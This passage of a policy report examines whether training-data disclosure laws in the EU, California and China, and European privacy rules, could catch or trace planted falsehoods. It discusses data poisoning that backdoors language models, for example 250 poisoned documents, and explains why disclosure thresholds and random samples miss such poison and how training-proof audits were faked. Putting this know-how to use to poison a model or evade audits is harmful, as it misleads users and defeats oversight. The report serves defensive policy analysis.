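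False statements, such as a reader's claim that a dam failed its inspection, are not usually illegal. A provider could therefore complete this part fully and truthfully without having checked any page for accuracy. The provider also need not describe how it selects data to make a model more capable, so it can leave out the quality filters that remove most web pages.

### Dates, updates and fines

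The duty began on 2 August 2025. A provider must publish the summary no later than the day the model goes on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. This also applies to providers of open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some other paperwork.

Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they explain each gap. This concession is sensible because nobody can reconstruct source records that a developer threw away years ago. However, summaries of older models may lack the details that an investigator needs.

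If a provider trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. According to the European Commission, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. It then has to describe only the data it added. Most companies that adapt an existing model therefore publish no summary, even though Souly and colleagues also poisoned a later stage of training.

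The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work.

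The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act but did not change the duty to publish a summary, the dates for doing so or the fines. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also lowered the maximum fine for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, but only for breaches of other parts of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's overview, confirms that the regulation did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The European Commission had also kept the option of reviewing the template before enforcement began, but the version on its website is still the one from July 2025.

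### Looking for planted text in a summary

Suppose a provider trains a model on 260 billion tokens of text, all from public datasets. This is as much text as the largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiment learned from. The provider must name a dataset if it supplies more than 3% of the text:

0.03 × 260 billion = 7.8 billion tokens

The 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in that experiment contained about 420,000 tokens:

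7.8 billion ÷ 420,000 ≈ 18,600

The provider would have to name a dataset only if it were more than 18,000 times the size of the successful poison. If an attacker uploaded the 250 documents to a public repository as a small dataset, and the provider included it in the training data, the provider could describe it in the summary with a phrase such as "other English-language text".

Lowering the threshold would not help much. At 0.1%, a dataset would still have to be about 600 times the size of the poison to be named. An attacker could also avoid any threshold by placing the documents where a much larger dataset would pick them up. The summary would then name only that larger dataset.

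Now suppose that the provider ran its own crawler and the 250 documents are comments on a large newspaper's website. The newspaper's domain is on the published list. A reader of the summary would learn that the provider scraped the newspaper, that the site ranked in the top tenth by size, and that the crawl took place between, say, March 2025 and February 2026. The reader might also learn that the provider collected news sites in several languages and that its crawler obeyed robots.txt.

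None of this would make a reader suspicious, because one would expect a large newspaper to be on the list. The summary would not show which articles the provider used, whether its software kept the comments, whether its filters later removed them, or whether the newspaper supplied ten thousand tokens or a billion.

The claim about the dam is even harder to find, because it is a single comment on a local newspaper's site. The summary would not name the newspaper if the page came from Common Crawl, and might not if the provider scraped it directly, because a small newspaper could fall outside the top 10%. The newspaper could then ask the provider. The European Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain and trained on protected works from it. But providers can refuse, and a yes would confirm only that the newspaper's content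 was used, not which page it came from.

The summary is more useful when an entire website exists to spread falsehoods. Some sites in the Pravda network have published tens of thousands of articles, which could put them in the top 10% of sites in a provider's crawl. A researcher could compare the published list with a list of known propaganda sites in a few minutes and warn the provider about any matches. This check would miss copies of the same text on other websites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state material. It would also miss any propaganda site that the provider used only through Common Crawl.

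Providers can publish the summary after training ends, so it can't be relied on to catch a problem source before the model is trained on it. A warning might still lead the provider to leave a site out of the next model's data. Preparing the summary could also help inside the company, because a provider can rank its domains only if it knows which domain each page came from. The template does not require providers to keep records more detailed than that.

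The summary fails the trace test more clearly, because it doesn't identify individual documents. At best, it can narrow a search to a dataset or website, or rule out a model whose data is too old.

### The Commission's reasons and the objections

The European Commission mainly argues that the Act calls for a summary, and that a list of individual works would go beyond that. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, so providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), the slides that presented the January draft, describes the principle as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

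The summary treats sources differently for the same reason. Public datasets are already public, so naming them reveals little. Copyright holders who have licensed their work already know because they signed the contract, so the Commission saw little need to tell them again. This makes sense for copyright but not for false content, because a person misled by an error in a publisher's archive does not know that the publisher sold the archive to a developer.

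The AI Office's draft was stricter than the final template in most respects, though not all:

| | Draft, January 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount of data | A figure for each modality | One of three bands |
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% | Those above 3% |
| Unlicensed private datasets to list | Those above 5% | Those already publicly known |
| Scraped domains to list | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10%, "representative" across modalities |
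| Removal of content | Anything the provider considers unwanted | Illegal content |

The last change matters most for injected falsehoods. The draft would have required providers to describe what they considered unwanted and list their measures against it, such as blacklists, keywords and automated classifiers. A provider that blocked known propaganda sites would probably have mentioned it, and readers could have asked other providers why they did not. The draft would not have forced anyone to filter out false content, since each provider decided what was unwanted, but it would have let the public compare providers.

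Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) blames the changes on industry lobbying. Open Future, a think tank that had worked on a rival template with the Mozilla Foundation, wanted exact figures for dataset size and composition, more information about licensed data, and technical details of filtering. It warned that a provider could satisfy the final template by stating that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". It also feared that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to keep the 2027 deadline.

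The European Federation of Journalists objected that providers have to reveal only the top 10% of scraped domains, which makes it harder for authors to prove that a developer took their work. An opinion article in Scottish Legal News, *The EU’s AI training data template*, argued that the summary favours licensing deals with large publishers over deals with individual creators.

These objections are fair on copyright and openness, but most of the proposed remedies would do little about planted text. Open Future's template would have required a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000, for each modality. In the newspaper example, a weighted list would show roughly how much text the newspaper supplied, but not that some of it came from strangers in the comments.

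Some copyright holders and campaign groups went further in the 2024 consultation and asked providers to disclose every work they used. Such a list could have helped to trace a falsehood if it included web addresses and capture dates. AI companies opposed naming individual works or addresses, partly because they said too much detail could create security vulnerabilities. This concern is valid for poisoning, because an attacker who knows exactly which pages a developer uses also knows where to plant the next comment. Providers could avoid the danger of publishing the list by keeping the same records privately and showing them to a regulator or an investigator when a falsehood turns up, but the template does not require that either.

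## What developers have published in the EU, and whether it can be checked

Providers have had to publish summaries since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not punish those that didn't, and most large developers waited. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, is labelled "v1" and dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for developers' summaries of their training content and grades them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the lab found four in January 2026. The four summaries covered a small model from Hugging Face, the Swiss public model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and an image generator from Bria AI. The researchers also graded an unlabelled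 Microsoft document that resembled the template. They had first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries.

The leading developers had still published no summaries in March. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers suspected that companies were exploiting the delay between the duty taking effect and its enforcement. They pointed out that small open-source teams had managed to fill in the form.

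The number then rose quickly. Five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, it had found 80 and judged that 46 were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *GPAI Training Transparency*). MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary in August, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had also published theirs by December.

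The 80 summaries counted in December include some for old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 from 2023, which did not need summaries until August 2027. The count of 46 missing summaries depends on the lab's own reading of the law. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that one document might cover both if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. The count may also be too low, because it includes no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba or Moonshot.

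### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. A grader scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and important questions count for more. The researchers average the scores within each of eight parts, seven from the template and one for the document as a whole, and then average the eight results.

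Each summary gets two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

The December grades for six providers are below. The last column counts each provider's other models that lack a summary the lab thinks they should have.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness | Missing summaries |
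|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by then. Only 11 earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or worse. Most of the 11 came from small companies and public projects.

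Part of the difference comes from where the providers got their data. The lab leaves out any part of the template that does not apply, and some of the best-graded providers had little to disclose. According to a comparison by the blogger Kieran Maynard, Apertus uses public datasets and reports no crawler of its own, and Bria trained its model only on licensed images. Maynard also found that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources in its summary, so a reader cannot tell whether a blank means no.

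A good grade is also weak evidence that a reader could trace false content. Web scraping is only one of the eight parts, so a provider that left it blank and filled in everything else perfectly would score 87.5%, slightly more than the 87.0% that earned Bria's model a B+ for transparency in January. One of the lab's criteria is correctness, but its graders do not compare the documents with the training data, so a well-written false summary could get an A.

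### What is missing from the summaries

In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that, in the 39 summaries then available, no provider had named the websites it crawled, although providers are supposed to list the top 10% of domains in the template. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers either. The lab has since found 41 more summaries, which this finding does not cover.

Without the lists of domains, readers can't compare a provider's sources with a list of known propaganda sites, which was the summary's best use against false content. They also can't tell whether a provider collected comments from large forums. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no scraped domains listed in Anthropic's summaries.

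Most providers named Common Crawl but did not say which snapshot they used. Naming it would be easy and would help an investigator considerably, because the snapshots are public and indexed by web address. If a provider named the March 2026 snapshot, the newspaper in the dam example could look up its article and learn that the page was in the provider's raw material, but not whether it got through the provider's filters. When a provider writes only "Common Crawl", the newspaper has to search the whole archive, and a match shows only that the provider might have used the page.

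The lab also objected to vague wording, which is hard to disprove. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content.

### What the AI Office has done

Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act have allowed the AI Office to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

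The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety, and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

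The companies that received the Commission's information requests are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name them, and it described the requests as a step before any formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A company that ignores a request can expect another one and then a fine. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have released any replies or announced a fine over a summary.

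DeepSeek and others published their summaries in the months after the requests. The requests may have encouraged them, but the timing alone does not prove it. The reported questions about training data concerned copyright, not false claims.

The office's powers also have limits. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act does not directly allow the Commission to inspect premises or interview staff when it supervises these models, although the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms do. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would bring the office closer to the data.

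For now, the AI Office depends largely on others to notice problems. WilmerHale explains that the Commission will not audit the content of training data but can act on complaints. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

### Who could spot a false summary

A regulator that checks only whether companies have filled in a form may enforce very little. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare AI training disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two injunctions over misleading labels.

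Shen and colleagues call this an enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone checks. They think the EU is better placed than California, whose training data law, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it. But training data is harder to check than food, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in cereal, while a trained model contains no list of the web pages it was trained on.

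An employee who worked on the data would be most likely to recognise a false summary, so the whistleblower channel is important. A company that sold data to the provider might also notice if the summary left out that category of data. Website owners can see crawlers in their server logs, but they need to know which provider runs each crawler, and a visit does not show that the provider trained on the page.

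Researchers can test the finished model by prompting it, as DFRLab did when it had Llama complete a Russian propaganda article. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text. The lack of a match does not show that the text was absent from the training data because, as Shen and colleagues explain, a model can memorise a document without ever repeating it. They also cite research in which models produced passages word for word that were not in their training data, so a match can mislead when the passage is short or predictable.

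Researchers have the most trouble detecting omissions from the summary. They can test whether a model was trained on a particular document that the summary does not cover, but they first have to guess which document, because they cannot test every page on the web.

A recent court case shows how hard this is for an outsider. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. Szpunar therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and advised the court not to answer them, but accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions. Publishers can observe that kind of use in live search, but not training.

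The opinion does not bind the court. Still, Like Company knew exactly which articles it was asking about and could ask in a lawsuit. Someone who has only a false answer from a chatbot, and doesn't know where it came from, has neither advantage.

### How much an investigator needs to see

Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into five levels. The table applies them to the dam comment, assuming that the provider trained on it.

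| Level | What an outsider receives | What it would show about the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Description of size, content and processing | The provider used news articles |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How, when and from whom the provider got the data | The articles came from Common Crawl or the provider's crawler |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Yes, if asked about the right page |
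| 2b. Subset access | Samples or selected parts of the data | Almost certainly nothing |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | The comment itself |

The EU's public summary contains only level 1a and 1b information. Shen and colleagues found that this is too little for several of the goals lawmakers mention. For example, people who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information need membership access, which no current law requires. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a rule's goals and the information it requires a "specification gap".

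Their main comparison covers privacy, data quality, copyright, fair testing of models and the treatment of data workers. It does not cover planted falsehoods, but the same reasoning applies to them.

Membership access only works for someone who already has the source. If the newspaper suspects the comment under its article, it can submit the page and confirm that the page is in the training data. But a resident who hears from a chatbot that the dam failed its inspection does not know about the newspaper page, and so has nothing to submit.

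The resident needs to search for the claim itself. Shen and colleagues allow for this in a looser form of membership access that lets a person search for keywords, phrases or approximate matches. To be useful in an investigation, the search would also have to return each match's source record, because knowing only that the claim was in the data would not show whether it came from a newspaper's staff or from a reader.

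Samples would hardly ever help. Suppose that a provider released a random million documents from a pool the size of Olmo 3's, 9.7 billion, and that the pool contained 250 poisoned ones. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample would be:

250 × 1,000,000 ÷ 9,700,000,000 ≈ 0.026

The chance of finding even one would be about 1 in 40. For the single dam comment, it would be about 1 in 9,700.

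Finding a falsehood that nobody has reported yet requires full access to the training data, because the investigator does not know what to search for. Keeping it out of the model also requires access before training, when usually only the developer has the data. An outside investigator can therefore realistically hope only to trace a falsehood after training.

Phrase search already exists for at least one model's training data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how researchers used a Swiss supercomputer to build a full-text index of the open data used to train Apertus. The index supports approximate matching, so a search can find text that differs slightly from the query. The index would be more useful to the newspaper than Apertus's A+ summary.

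Other developers could offer a similar search without releasing their data. They would probably have to restrict who could use it or how often, because an attacker could plant a hundred different comments and then search for them to see which got through the filters.

Better information would not necessarily change what developers do, a problem that Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Most developers of large models train them on as much of the web as they can collect, so a customer who distrusts that practice has few alternatives. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies ran little risk by declaring too much. An AI developer could similarly publish thousands of sources without indicating which ones mattered.

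Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and campaign groups, who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this for the public summaries, but it can only work with what providers choose to write.

### Checking records that stay private

A developer that will not publish its training data could still let an auditor examine it in confidence. One precedent is a US district court ruling, cited by Shen and colleagues, that allowed copyright holders to inspect a developer's training data.

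Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might search for exact strings of words and miss paraphrases, translations and misspellings. This would be a serious weakness in a search for false claims, especially if the developer had a model rewrite its web pages before training. An auditor would need software that searches by meaning, and enough time and computing power to run it on billions of documents.

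An auditor also has to know that the data they are shown is the data the developer used. One way to check is an audit trail, a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the training. Donaghy and colleagues' records for OPEN-1B are an example, though that model is small and its data is public.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a general version in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the order of the data. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training for each and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The verifier cannot require an exact match because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The researchers demonstrated the method on small image classifiers.

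That tolerance makes cheating possible. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) produced fake logs that passed the check and took much less computation than real training. A verifier who repeats only a few steps can also miss small additions. If a developer secretly added 250 documents to 250 different steps, a verifier who repeated one step in a thousand at random would have a 22% chance of repeating any of those steps.

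A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof offers a stronger guarantee but requires much more computation. It lets a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the dataset. It cannot later match that code to a different dataset. The developer then proves mathematically that training on the committed dataset produced the model.

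Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. The method is a long way from working on commercial models. The smallest language model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment was 60 times as large as the classifier, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps on far more data.

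All of these checks are designed to expose a developer who lies about its data, but when someone else plants a falsehood there, the developer is usually honest and has been fooled too. If the dam comment is in the declared dataset, a perfect cryptographic proof will confirm that the model learned from it without flagging it as false. The proof would help later, when someone searches the dataset for the claim, by showing that the developer had not removed any embarrassing pages first.

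A provider could give part of that assurance with little effort by publishing, on the day it releases a model, a single hash computed from its complete list of source records. The hash would reveal nothing about the pages, but an auditor looking for the dam comment two years later could recompute it and confirm that the list had not changed. The auditor would still have to trust that the list was complete when the provider made it.

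## Training-data rules and proposals outside the EU AI Act

California's governor signed the state's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), on 28 September 2024, eight weeks after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Developers have had to comply since 1 January 2026. The law applies to more companies than the AI Act but requires less detail from them. China's rules and some recent security proposals go further in one respect, because they call for someone to examine the data itself.

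### Who has to publish under AB 2013

California's AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, whether or not people pay to use it. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. This can include fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

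A firm that fine-tunes an open model to answer the public's questions would usually fall below the EU's threshold for publishing a summary of its training data, but it might well have to publish one in California. California's wider coverage helps against data poisoning, because Souly and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison the later stages of training too.

California's law covers systems released since January 2022. It counts testing and validation as training, so developers must also describe the data they use for those steps. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), there is no exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

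Everyone else must post documentation on their own website before each release, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* does this in fewer than 300 words, for all of the company's systems at once:

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Publicly available data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers |
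| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points (a range is enough) | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data has copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some may have copyright protection, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | It gets some data through partnerships |
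| Whether they include personal information | Some may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Various techniques, to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

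The collection dates could have helped someone investigate the claim about the dam, as they do in an EU summary. But OpenAI gives a single answer for all its systems, and the period has no end date, so an investigator can't use it to rule out any model. The answer about processing doesn't help either, because "accuracy" refers to the models, and the techniques might include blocking known propaganda sites or might have nothing to do with false content.

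OpenAI's California disclosure does not name Common Crawl, which most providers name in their EU summaries. Anthropic's does not identify specific datasets either, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Goodwin expects other developers to base their disclosures on these two. In practice, AB 2013 currently fails both tests, because developers can publish after training, which is too late to catch a falsehood, and they describe their sources too broadly for anyone to trace one.

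California could demand more, but it is unclear how much more. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that AB 2013 does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. It also has no official form, so nobody can grade the Californian summaries against a template the way the AI Accountability Lab grades the European ones.

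California's AB 2013 also does not specify an enforcer or a penalty, which widens the enforcement gap that Shen and colleagues describe. The state would likely enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcing the law.

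### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that named broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. The company called this a precaution and asked the court to stop California from demanding more.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies most heavily on trade secrets. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that its sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods were all trade secrets, because a rival who knew them could fill the gaps in its own data. For example, most developers of a legal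 model might use the courts' own websites, while one gained an edge from Justia, a less obvious source. xAI also objected that the law reaches back to 2022, although the company had begun building its datasets in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.

Sokhansanj thinks the retroactive part of California's law could strengthen xAI's claim. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general disclosures without apparent difficulty. If California accepted those as sufficient, xAI would have to explain why it could not do the same.

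xAI next objected that the law forces it to speak. American free-speech law protects the choice not to speak, even about plain facts, and courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that compel speech. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. A federal appeals court had used that standard in 2024 against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. xAI also claimed that California wanted to influence models' output by exposing data the state considered biased.

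Finally, xAI argued that the law is too vague to follow. It does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law (PPC Land, 2026). On trade secrets, Bernal found that xAI had described the industry generally without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On speech, the judge decided that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. The law therefore faced intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial state interest and a rule no broader than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but a company must show that it is likely to win before a court will suspend a law.

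Bernal found the vagueness argument least persuasive, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. But that doesn't fully settle what counts as one dataset. If every website does, a developer must produce a long list that would include the newspaper in the dam example, whereas a description as short as OpenAI's is enough if the whole public internet is one dataset. Whether the law can help anyone trace a falsehood depends largely on which reading is right, and no court has decided.

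xAI also argued that consumers learn more from tests of a model's answers than from a description of its data. For false content, this is partly true. NPR and GDI found chatbots repeating false stories without knowing anything about the training data. But a test can reveal only the falsehoods that someone thinks to ask about, and it does not show where the chatbot got them.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. California told the court in July that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for a relaxed standard of review for laws that require accurate information about commercial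 products. A group of AI researchers also filed a brief, which warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions that a model has already seen (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)).

In its September reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force during the appeal, which will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The main case is on hold until the appeal is decided.

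If the court hearing xAI's challenge to AB 2013 applies strict scrutiny and strikes the law down, nearly any law that requires disclosure could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. That includes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both contain transparency requirements for AI developers.

xAI's trade-secret claim would be much stronger if a law made developers publish the address of every page they used, because the company could then point to exactly the details its rivals want. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and that under other rules sensitive details go only to regulators. A duty to keep detailed source records and show them to a regulator in confidence would probably be easier to defend under the US Constitution than a duty to publish them.

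### American bills for copyright holders

Other American proposals on training data mostly concern copyright. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) in February 2025. Its April 2025 version would let copyright owners ask developers of generative AI about the use of their works in training. According to PPC Land, the TRAIN Act, introduced in Congress in July 2025, would require AI developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

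A right to ask about particular works would reveal more about individual documents than AB 2013 does. In the dam example, the newspaper could ask about its own article and might learn that the developer had trained on it. Like membership access, this right could pass the trace test only when the person asking already suspects the right page, but it also requires that person to own the copyright. It would not help catch the comment, because owners would be asking whether a work was used, not whether it is true.

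### Checking sources in China

China's rules require developers to check their sources before they train a model. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

Under the 2024 document, a developer must assess each source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and harmful". The developer must check the material again after collection. It must also keep collection records for data it scraped itself, licences for open datasets and contracts for data it bought.

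The document then requires two checks of the finished collection. People must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of the risks the document lists. Software must check at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must pass.

These thresholds are better suited to detecting sources that are bad throughout. A site that exists to spread falsehoods might fail the first check if the assessor recognised its articles as false and counted them as harmful. A newspaper with one false comment would pass easily, because a site with 10,000 pages could have 500 bad ones and still qualify.

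The random sample is even less likely to catch a small attack. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden in a pool the size of Olmo 3's, the expected number in a sample of 4,000 would be:

250 × 4,000 ÷ 9,700,000,000 ≈ 0.0001

A reviewer would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing any of the poisoned documents. The collection would also pass with up to 160 bad items in the sample. Software that checked a tenth of the data would reach about 25 of the poisoned documents on average, but a filter for forbidden words or topics would find nothing to flag in a calm sentence about a dam.

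"Illegal and harmful" information overlaps with false information, but the two are not the same. The document lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, discrimination and infringing other people's rights. "False and harmful information" is one of them, and plain inaccuracy is listed separately, for services that need high reliability, such as medical advice. A developer might therefore have to exclude an accurate report about a banned political subject but could keep a false one about a safety inspection. The state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found in training data would presumably be allowed too, since it came from the government that sets the rules.

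The duty to keep records may be more useful than the checks. If a developer records each page it collects, an investigator with access to those records could trace a false claim back to its source after training. A record that listed only the sites crawled would be no more useful than the EU's list of domains.

### European privacy guidance on scraping

European privacy law also applies when developers choose their sources. On 8 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI and took comments until 30 October. *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarizes the draft.

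The guidelines explain how the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies to scraped data. The GDPR covers any collection that contains personal data, which in practice includes most web scraping. Developers usually rely on a "legitimate interest" in the data. They must then show that they need to scrape it, and they must weigh their interest against the rights of the people concerned. The type of website, the scale of collection and whether the site tries to block scrapers all matter. Developers should also consider narrower criteria for what they collect.

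A developer that follows this advice has to consider its sources before training, when it could still remove a falsehood, but it will be looking for privacy risks. A propaganda site that contains little personal data could look less risky than a local newspaper's comment section, which is full of readers' names and opinions. The developer might leave out the comments to protect privacy and exclude the claim about the dam by accident.

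The draft also covers the GDPR's general principle of accuracy, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. The principle applies only to information about people, so nobody could use it to challenge a false statement about a dam. If the commenter had also accused a named inspector of faking the report, the inspector could ask the developer to correct or erase the accusation.

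Like anyone who asks an organisation for their data, the inspector would also be entitled to any available information about where it came from. This is closer to a legal right to trace a falsehood than anything in AB 2013 or the AI Act's public summary. However, the developer has to provide only the information it still has, and if its software discarded web addresses during processing, it may have nothing to provide. The draft guidelines would have developers publish information about their scraping sources where possible, but a general list would not show the inspector which page the falsehood came from.

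European privacy law could therefore pass the trace test for false claims about identifiable people, if the developer has kept source records. It could pass the catch test only by chance, when a developer avoids a source for privacy reasons and that source contains the falsehood.

### Proposals that address poisoning

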